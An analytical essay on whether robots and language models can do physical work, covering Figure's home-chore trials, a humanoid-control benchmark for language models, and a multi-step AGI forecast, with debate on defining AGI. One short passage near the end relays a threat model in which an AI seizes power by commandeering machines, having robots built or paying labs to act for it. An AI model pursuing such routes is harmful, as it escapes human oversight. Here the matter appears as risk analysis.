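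The language model has broad knowledge, so it could work out from a photograph which dishes can't go in a dishwasher, even if no robot had ever demonstrated this. But it is slow. In one of the simulated tests described below, Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision, compared with milliseconds for specialised robot models. A plate that slips off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A robot that updates its movements 200 times a second could make 80 adjustments in that time, while the language model would still be working on its next command. The model can partly get around this by writing code that reacts on its own, for instance by tightening the grip when the plate starts to slide, but it has to anticipate the slip when it writes the code.

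### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Robots have done impressive things in rehearsed settings for years. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company's account of its own model, argues that doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects is a bigger challenge than agility. According to *RDT2*, a 2026 conference paper about another robot model, most systems still work well only in the settings and on the hardware used to train them.

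Figure designed the trials of Helix 2.5, its latest model, to test this. It chose 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data, and gave the robot three chores:

- **Toys.** Put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket.
- **Towels.** Fold four towels and put them in a basket.
- **Bed.** Put two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, and smooth the duvet.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set in advance. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and the corners of a folded towel had to meet within about an inch. There was no partial credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

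Before the trials, Figure pretrained the model on Index, its collection of videos of people going about everyday activities. It then trained the model further on each chore in other locations, which produced a separate version for each one. The homes and objects were therefore new to the model, but the chores weren't. For comparison, Figure trained a second set of models in the same way but without Index. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copies the counts from the company's chart:

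| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without pretraining as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. The two sets of models differed only in pretraining, and Infobae reports that the evaluations were blind, so the comparison is good evidence that watching people helps robots cope with new homes.

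The 56% is harder to interpret. Figure chose the chores and homes and decided what counted as a pass, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. There were also four or five attempts at each chore per home on average, so one awkward bedroom could cause several failures. This makes the result less certain than if the 420 attempts had been unrelated.

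The tasks are difficult partly because the robot must complete the whole chore. If its chance of success is the same for each of 14 toys and independent of the others, a 40% success rate for the full set implies about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% for each of the four towels. The robot was much better at handling single objects than at finishing a job, but a parent who wants a tidy room needs the whole job done.

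Figure also says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of Index, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a large number of towel-folding videos. But 1.9% could still be a lot of video. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that Figure collects about 35 minutes of new video every second through a phone app and wearable cameras. At that rate, 1.9% of a single day's video would be more than 950 hours. Nobody has shown how well Helix 2.5 does at a chore that is rare or absent in the data.

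The company's other results are promising but limited. Helix 2.5 matched an earlier model's success rate on one task with half as much task-specific data, even though the earlier model had trained in the place where Figure tested it. Figure also trained four models of the same size on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount. It used the runs with less data to predict, very accurately, the gap between predicted and recorded movements for the model with the most data. Nobody knows how much that gap must shrink to improve task success by a given amount, such as ten more beds made out of 140.

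In Figure's videos, the robot took about a minute and a half to tidy a room, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), and when it failed to grasp the last object it tried again from another angle. It spent more than five minutes on four towels. Epoch AI found in a 2026 review of robotics that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but it doesn't consider speed the main obstacle. Slowness matters less if a household robot can work while its owner is out, but then it can't depend on someone nearby to rescue it.

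### Nine language models and a load of laundry

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has tested the other approach. In October 2026 it previewed a benchmark in which language models controlled a real robot arm in its laboratory. On 25 November it followed this with a simulated humanoid that has to walk, look around and use two hands at once. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) explains the design:

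1. A model gets control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.
2. For each of ten tasks, it has five practice attempts, each in a different scene.
3. It may keep only the files it has written, such as notes and code.
4. It then makes ten scored attempts in new scenes, with a different room, lighting and layout each time. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files.

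A full success scores 100, and an unfinished attempt can earn part of that. The overall score is the average over the ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, lists the results for all nine models:

| Model | Score | Full successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 | |
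| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | |

Every model steered the robot through the navigation task without moving a package, and most could usually play a full melody on a toy piano. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at navigating, playing the piano, adding numbers with an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks, which included watering plants, making pour-over coffee and playing a winning chess move.

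Handling ordinary household objects was much harder. Together, the nine models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they got no laundry into the washing machine. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven models broke it at least once, although Artificial Analysis had told them it was fragile.

Grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers around it, a method that doesn't work for a sock. The simulated hands may be partly responsible, since a person controlling them would probably struggle too. A human baseline with the same robot would help show how much of the problem comes from the hands and how much from the models.

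Newer models scored much higher than older ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored 46.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 less than three months later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Fable 5.1. If progress continued at anything like this pace, models would soon approach the maximum score. But gains on tasks such as the piano and the abacus can raise the average a lot, and no model had a single full success on laundry.

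### The same model with better controls

A small physical experiment shows that a robot's results depend heavily on the software connecting it to the AI model. Robocurve had Astra use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra had to wait for another round of AI processing after each command. Robocurve then added tools, developed with OpenAI's Codex, that let Astra change the speed of movements and send several commands at once.

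| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both conditions used the same model and the same limit on how often the software could call it. If the new controls made no difference to success, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But ten successes out of ten don't show that Astra now succeeds every time, because a system that works 75% of the time would get the same result in about one experiment in 18.

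As with the two harnesses in ARC-AGI-3, a low score may reflect the controls rather than the model, and engineers can sometimes raise it quickly without any training. The cost is still far too high for the job. A person paid $20 an hour could stand up three bottles in perhaps ten seconds, which is about six cents of labor.

### Tests of other robot models

Two simulated benchmarks compare general language models with models built for robots. Nvidia researchers ran Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of object-handling tasks, without any training on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports the results:

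| Controller | Success rate | Speed or AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuous coding session | 74.8% | About $36.40 per success |
| Astra giving direct commands | 66.3% | About $1.96 per success, 18.56 seconds per decision |
| Best specialised model on the leaderboard | 51.0% | |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (Nvidia) | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

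The 51.0% comes from the public leaderboard rather than Nvidia's own runs, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Nvidia had no obvious reason to make its own robot model look worse than OpenAI's, which makes the result more credible than a company's claims about itself. But the simulation removes much of the penalty for being slow. It can be paused for 18 seconds until a decision is made, whereas a real cup on the edge of a shelf could fall in that time.

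Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes RoboDojo, an academic benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Astra briefly had the highest average score because it did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models did better. Another model could have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

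Independent results on real robots are scarcer. The Chinese company X Square Robot reported that its WALL-OSS-1.0 model completed 55.1% of 312 tasks on real robots, without demonstrations or task-specific training. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) cautions that the company ran the evaluation itself, and that 55.1% isn't the chance of success with an arbitrary instruction in a home or warehouse. The rate is close to that of Figure's Helix 2.5, but X Square varied the tasks, whereas Figure tested the same three chores in different homes. Nobody outside Figure appears to have repeated its home trials.

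Such trials are expensive, and small details can ruin them. Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, but an unusually rough carpet tripped it. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a computer chip had bent out of position. A simulation would include either problem only if someone had thought of it.

### Whether robots need their own kind of AI

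OpenAI has disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. OpenAI says the researchers had expected to build on video-generating models, but found that general models such as Astra could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the change to mean that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem.

AGI forecasts depend partly on how closely progress in physical work is tied to progress in desk work. Physical skill might follow soon after AI masters desk work if the same model can do both, but it could lag by many years if robots need their own training data and slow real-world trials.

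Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could well become good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because Astra reacts slowly and is far too large to run on a robot, which would need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. Shi also expects robots to keep using small, specialised models. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics company, adds that robotics companies' robots are already gaining experience in factories, experience that AI laboratories may lack.

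These objections don't rule out a close link. A large model could plan the work and write training programs for a small one that controls the hands, which would avoid the delay. The laundry result is the strongest evidence against a quick transfer, because the nine models could reason through a chess problem but couldn't put a shirt in a drum. OpenAI's reorganisation is weak evidence either way, since the company is also under pressure to cut costs. It still plans to build a humanoid, and chief executive Sam Altman hopes to show it in public in 2027.

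### Making things

Putting toys in a basket only requires moving objects. Assembly, construction and repair also require parts to fit, hold and work afterwards, and much less evidence exists on how well robots do these tasks.

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites an industry count of five million factory robots in operation worldwide in 2025. Most work well because the factory is arranged to suit them, rather than because they have general skill. If every door panel arrives in the same position, a robot arm can repeat one movement for years, but the same arm would be useless in a stranger's garage.

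In 2025, BMW tried a more flexible robot, the Figure 02 humanoid, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. For ten months, it picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and helped to produce over 30,000 cars. No home trial has tested a robot on real work for this long.

The robot did only one step of the process, though, and BMW had to add safety barriers and partitions to the plant and improve its 5G coverage. The totals don't include how often a worker had to step in.

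Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A robot with that success rate working at the BMW pilot's pace would fail about three times an hour. Someone would have to watch it unless it could fix a misplaced part itself and keep the line moving.

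Neither pilot tested whether a robot could assemble a whole product. The closest result in Artificial Analysis's benchmark is GPT-6.2 Astra's score of ten out of ten at fitting a single part onto a cart in simulation. To build the model car in the harder Metaculus question, a robot would have to fit many different parts together in the right order, although it would only need to succeed once.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of construction or repair. Repair is probably harder to test, because two cars with the same rattle may have different faults. A mechanic has to find the cause, free a rusted bolt without snapping it and notice if another part is about to fail. A robot can't learn this only from recordings of successful repairs, because much of the skill is knowing what to do when the planned repair goes wrong. A definition of AGI that covers every occupation includes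 this work, so the lack of tests is a large gap in the evidence.

### One good video, new homes and months of work

A video can show that a robot has done a task at least once. In January 2026, Figure filmed a robot that, without help, unloaded a dishwasher, put the contents away, reloaded the machine and started it. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 consecutive actions in four minutes. If each action had an independent 99% chance of success, the whole sequence would work 54% of the time. At 95% per action, it would work about once in 23 attempts. A company could film a success in either case by trying enough times, so viewers can't tell which figure is closer to the robot's actual rate.

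The 30-home trials are better evidence because Figure counted its failures, but they don't show how the robot would do as a permanent household helper. If a family wanted the toys, towels and bed done every day, and each chore had an independent 56% chance of success, all three would succeed on only about 18% of days (0.56³). Figure's actual rates for the three chores give 17%. If the same difficult homes cause most of the failures, all three chores would succeed more often in the other homes, but the average across all homes couldn't exceed 40%, the success rate for toys.

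Long-term work needs a far lower failure rate than any of these trials could measure. A robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 repetitions without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Over the 90,000 parts of the BMW pilot, it would fail about 90 times, or roughly once every 14 hours of work. Testers would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show with reasonable confidence that a robot is this reliable, while Figure made 420 attempts.

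Some failures matter more than others. A robot that leaves one toy on the floor has still saved a parent some work, while one that drops a pan of boiling water may never get a second chance. A robot can also correct many of its mistakes, and Helix 2.5's success rate of about 40% for all 14 toys already includes retries of failed grasps. Another try at each missed toy would raise that rate to about 95% if each try had an independent 94% chance of success. But many of the remaining failures are probably ones that another attempt wouldn't fix, such as a toy that has rolled out of reach.

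Robots have worked for long periods in familiar places. Besides the BMW pilot, Infobae reports that Figure's previous model ran a logistics operation for 200 hours, though it depended on training data from the place where it worked. Nobody appears to have published a trial that combines an unfamiliar place with months of work and no human help. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, but offers remote help from human operators for difficult tasks. That may be a sensible way to sell an unfinished product, and it gives 1X more data, but a robot that needs this help doesn't meet a definition of AGI that requires unaided machines.

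Engineers would have to halve Helix 2.5's 44% failure rate almost nine times to reach 0.1%. Doing so by the end of 2030 would take a halving about every six months, and these chores cover only a small part of physical work. Nobody has tracked failures on a fixed set of real-world tasks for long enough to know whether that pace is realistic. None of these trials gives a probability that robots will be able to do all physical work by then.

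## A forecast that counts physical work: less than 1% by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all human work, including physical work, by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote the paper for an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

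The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, which has to cover computing, a share of the training costs and a robot body where the job needs one. They also require the AI to be at work on a large scale by 2043. A superhuman AI that was too expensive to replace most workers would not count, and neither would robots that could do most manual jobs but cost more than low-paid people. The target is harder in this respect than the one in the AI Impacts survey, which only requires machines to be capable of the work.

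### Ten steps and their product

| Step | Estimate for 2043 | Estimate for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
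| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, such as by advising one | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the overall chance is the product:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

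This result depends less on robots than one might expect, since removing the robot step raises the product only to 0.7%. The running-cost step lowers the product the most. The five technical steps alone multiply to about 1%.

### The technical steps in late 2026

**Algorithms.** In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought something fundamental was missing, because AI still couldn't reliably walk, drive, replace radiologists or simulate the 302 neurons of a small worm. They noted that the best walking robots relied on hand-written control software. Figure has since replaced more than 100,000 lines of such code with a neural network, and Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities. Radiologists still have jobs, and AI still lacks a dependable long-term memory. Even so, their 60% estimate looks too low for a deadline 17 years away, and about 85% seems fairer.

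**Learning speed.** An AI that learned to bake by making a hundred soufflés, learning from each one before starting the next, would take at least as long as a person. If AI had to learn every job this way, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue, a system invented shortly before 2043 might not be able to work as a chemist or lawyer until 2073. They suggest three ways around the problem: realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many machines that practise in parallel and share what they learn.

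Robot companies now use all three. The Hindustan Times reports that the San Francisco start-up Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work, and that AgiBot's remote-controlled robots practise in a mock convenience store in Shanghai. A commenter on the forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* had already objected that parallel learning was the standard approach in AI. Sanders argues in another comment that the slow part is the repeated cycle of deploying a system, gathering data and retraining it, rather than the training run itself. His argument is good for kitchens and building sites but weaker for desk work, much of which software can simulate. The estimate of 40% looks too low, and 70% is a reasonable revision, though nobody has shown an AI learning a whole trade this way.

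**Running cost.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. That much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023, up to 100,000 times too much. They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times as cost-effective. They had no idea how AGI's needs would compare with the brain's, so they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from a 100,000th of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. Combining the two gives a 16% chance of meeting the cost limit. Combinations that cost roughly $25 to $30 an hour just miss the limit, and counting them as successes would raise the estimate to about 26%.

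Costs in 2026 are already much closer to the limit. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 a game. A successful person typically needed eight minutes, so the AI cost about $2,500 per hour of human work. When Astra stood three bottles upright with robot arms, the AI cost $12.72 for a job that might take a person ten seconds, or roughly $4,600 an hour. For these two tasks, the cost still has to fall 100- to 200-fold. They are small tasks, and a system that could do every job might need far more computing. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave chips alone a 48% chance of improving at least 100-fold, and better software can also help. New controls cut the cost of the bottle task 13-fold without a new model. Together, this supports a figure of about 60%.

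**Robots.** The estimate of 60% still stands, because the price of robot bodies has fallen faster than robots' abilities have improved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed $10 of the $25 an hour for the robot's body and assumed 20,000 hours of service, which gives a maximum price of $200,000. According to the Hindustan Times, the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. If the body lasted 20,000 hours, it would cost little more than $1 an hour, but it is far from certain to last that long. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its robots' wires to survive at least 20 million bends, which would allow one bend every 3.6 seconds over 20,000 hours. Even a cheap, durable body is of little use while robots fail at nearly half of simple chores in unfamiliar homes.

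**Chips and power.** It is too early to judge this step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI might need anything from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion, when the world was making about two million advanced wafers a year. They considered success almost certain at the low end and almost impossible at the high end, and their average probability was 46%. They called 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales "blistering", but those sales then rose from a rate of about $16 billion a year in early 2023 to $115 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Sales don't measure wafer output, though, and a new chip factory still takes three to five years to build. The main unknown is how many chips AGI would need, so the 46% estimate can stand for now.

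With 85% for algorithms, 70% for learning and 60% for running cost, and everything else unchanged, the product is 3.7%, nine times the original forecast. Estimates of 75%, 55% and 40% would give 1.7%. Modest disagreements about a few steps therefore change the forecast a lot, but changing these three estimates alone would not be enough to make AGI by 2043 likely.

### Whether multiplying ten steps is fair

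Anyone who splits an event into enough uncertain stages can make it look improbable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates for the last two implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Each success was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chance at each remaining stage was higher than 50%.

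Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who know about the dangers of overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. In March 2016, a forecaster who gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination had to put something like 80% on his winning enough delegates and 90% on his then getting through the convention. Avoiding such high numbers because they sound rash would have made the overall forecast too low. With ten steps, a forecaster who never goes above 80% on a step can't reach an overall chance of more than 11%.

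Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and say they have avoided it. For example, they estimated their 46% for chips and power for a world where cheap AGI already looks achievable and investors are eager to build factories. When a reader on the forum objected that running costs and chip production were strongly correlated, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, and said their estimate for chips would have been much lower without that correlation. They also point to their 41% for 2100, which shows that their method can produce a high number.

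This defends the method, but their estimates don't fully follow it. Their chip estimate assigns a two-sevenths probability to AGI needing a billion wafers or more. By their own assumptions, a billion wafers would hold about 50 billion chips, and a tenth of the world's work is about a trillion hours a year. Even at $10,000 per chip, spread over five years of work, the chips alone would cost $100 an hour. But this step assumes that AGI already costs less than $25 an hour, so it should have excluded those cases. Excluding them raises the estimate from 46% to about 64%.

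The risks of derailment also depend on timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to arrive, if at all, in the last five years before the deadline, which leaves plenty of time for a war over Taiwan to destroy the chip supply. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to reduce these risks substantially. Together, their five estimates give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment. Suppose faster technical progress raises that to 60%, which is a guess:

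| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.4% |
| Algorithms 85%, learning 70%, running cost 60% | 3.7% |
| Chips and power 64% | 5.2% |
| No derailment 60% | 8.2% |
| Robots not required | 14% |

Progress on one step can thus make several others easier, which is why critics objected to multiplying the probabilities. Correcting for this raises the forecast from 3.7% to 8.2%. The event remains unlikely because the definition still requires AI to be cheap, physically skilled and in mass use.

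### The case for a long lag

If the definition includes physical work, the forecast depends on how long robots will lag behind AI that does desk work. The lag matters for the AI Futures forecast because, if AI could do all desk work by the end of 2027, a lag of just over three years would still put physical work beyond 2030.

In 1988, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the contrast now called Moravec's paradox. Computers could play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but they couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because evolution had been refining animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent. People do most of their walking without thinking, which makes it feel easy but also means that no programmer can simply write down how it works.

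Machine learning removes part of this obstacle, since a robot can learn skills from examples even when nobody can put those skills into words, but it needs a great many examples. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Developers got that text from the internet almost for free, but no similar collection of data exists for robot movements.

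More robots or more video might close the gap. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would need ten years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience, and a million robots would need about five weeks. Figure reportedly takes in 35 minutes of human video per second, or 2,100 years of video a year. At that rate it would take 48 years to reach 100,000, but only about five if the rate kept doubling every year. These comparisons are rough, because an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can gather data while they work.

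Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot and once led MIT's AI laboratory, thinks most of this data is of the wrong kind. In a 2025 essay he pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. People use them to notice that a glass is slipping or a screw has caught its thread, but video doesn't record what they feel. A company could therefore collect 100,000 years of video and still lack the touch data a robot needs to learn delicate work.

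Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, makes a similar point in the Hindustan Times. Robot hands can be extremely dexterous, he says, but they can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a single grain of sand by touch. Brooks's argument is stronger for jobs such as sewing or repairing an engine than for jobs that a robot can do by sight with a simple gripper. Engineers may also find ways for robots to do some delicate jobs without a humanlike sense of touch.

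Robots can also practice in simulation, but this has limits too. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares robots trained this way to a blind gymnast who performs a rehearsed routine beautifully until something unexpected gets in the way.

Finally, manufacturers have to build the robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year if 80% of the jobs needed one. Suppose companies made 20,000 humanoids in 2026. Output would reach 40 million in 2037 if it doubled every year, or in 2048 if it doubled every two years. Tesla took 13 years from the launch of its first car to making a million cars in a year. Demand may also be slow to appear. Counterpoint, a research firm, found that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or data collection.

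### The case for a short lag

The best reason to expect a short lag is that general models can already run robots without special training. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues that existing AI can already do the planning, so once robots can reliably perform individual skilled movements, it will be able to combine them into complex tasks. If he is right, Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years overstates how much robot data is missing, because the data only has to teach movement.

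OpenAI has closed two robotics teams, for nearly opposite reasons. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company wound down the first in 2020, and that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited a shortage of robot data. OpenAI disbanded the second, formed in 2024, in November 2026 because it had found that general models could control robots directly. The decision shows that people with access to unreleased models take this approach seriously, but not that it will work for most physical jobs.

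Cheaper hardware brings robots closer to the cost of human labour and lets companies use more of them to collect data. One of Righetti's first humanoids cost around $1 million new in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000, so companies could buy twenty robots for what one used to cost. But no one will rely on a robot that can't handle objects dependably, however low its price.

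AI may also speed up robotics research. The commenter who defended parallel learning argues that the difficulty of physical work implies a short lag, because if physical work is automated last, research will already be automated and can be used to automate it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are sceptical. They note that computers have helped design better chips for decades without a sudden jump in progress, and that major improvements in transistors took 12 to 40 years to get from prototype to mass production.

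Both arguments have some force, because research and construction speed up by different amounts. Suppose capable robots are ten years away, with six years of research followed by four years of building factories. AI that made the research five times as fast would cut the total to 5.2 years. Even if it made the research a hundred times as fast, the total would still be just over four years, unless AI also sped up the construction. Companies might also shorten the construction by converting existing car factories instead of building new ones.

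### Dates from both sides

Gajewski expects a robot to be able to assemble copies of itself before the end of 2028. Elon Musk promises "amazing abundance" from such machines, but that promise doesn't include a date by which robots will do most physical work. Goldberg said in August 2025 that the promised humanoid revolution wouldn't happen within two, five or even ten years. In January 2026, Brooks predicted that the robot hands in practical use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

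Gajewski and Brooks could both be right. A robot could assemble another from easy-to-grip parts in a specially arranged workshop and still be unable to mend a shirt. Gajewski's milestone would be important for manufacturing because it would directly address the shortage of robots. But it would be weak evidence about whether robots could do the thousands of jobs in places that nobody has arranged for them. Brooks's date seems more plausible for those jobs, since current robots struggle with ordinary objects and nobody has yet collected nearly as much touch data as text.

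Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast implies a chance well below 0.4% by the end of 2030, because they expected most of that probability to fall after 2037. The revised estimates give 8.2% by 2043, so the chance by the end of 2030 must be lower, and limits on robot production alone probably make it far lower. Even if companies tripled humanoid robot output every year from the assumed 20,000, they would make only about 1.6 million in 2030.

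## What "general" should mean: the arguments

Robots still fail at simple chores while language models break records in mathematics, so an AGI date depends heavily on whether the definition includes physical work. Some people would count only desk work, and others would count everything people do for a living. Still others would define AGI differently for each purpose, or stop using the term.

### Count desk work only

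In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could control existing robots and laboratory equipment.

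Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei thought such systems might be one to two years away. In the essay he sees a "decent chance" of that and a "very strong chance" that they will arrive within the next few years, but accepts that they could take much longer.

The best argument for leaving physical skills out of the definition is that AI companies are mainly building systems for desk work, and these could transform the world without robots. Millions of AI systems with expert skills, working without rest, could design drugs, run companies or break into power grids. A definition that also required physical work, such as plumbing, would be met only after much of this had happened. Physical ability also seems unnecessary for general intelligence in humans, since a paralysed physicist can still have it.

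Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once defined AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) takes this quotation from a 2024 article. An AI that matched an ordinary professional at every desk job would meet this definition but fall well short of Amodei's. A World Economic Forum council on AGI also leaves out physical tasks, and its working definition covers tasks that need human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings".

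An obvious objection is that an AI without a body depends on people to do physical work. It might design a promising drug, but somebody still has to grow the cells and test it. Amodei answers a version of this objection when he discusses whether AI could seize power. He says it could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or have robots built. He adds that people already do a lot for others they have never met. An AI could likewise email a laboratory and pay for an experiment.

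This is a good answer for anyone worried about what AI could make happen. It is weaker as a claim that AI can do human work, because a human technician still runs the experiment.

### Count physical work too

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, prefers an older standard. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He called leaving out physical work "a pretty major concession". The interview came out in October 2025 as *AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), so his forecast is for around 2035.

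Karpathy remembers a slightly stricter definition than the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires only "most" economically valuable work. But the charter doesn't exclude physical work, and neither did the early definitions from Minsky and Gubrud.

Much of the economy also depends on physical work. Karpathy guessed, without looking up the numbers, that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work people could do from home. That is probably too low. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Even by their estimate, more than half of wages go to people who have to do at least some of their work in person.

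Leaving out this work makes AI look closer to human ability even though the technology has not improved, just as a school could raise its pass rate by dropping the exam that most pupils fail.

The drawback of the stricter definition is that a warning based on it could come very late. AI might automate research, law and programming years before it could repair a roof, and a government that waited for AGI in Karpathy's sense would miss all of that. Karpathy accepts that desk work is important, and values it at a few trillion dollars a year in the United States alone. He only wants people to admit that they have made the target easier. Governments can follow his advice and still get an early warning if they use another name, such as "powerful AI", for the earlier event.

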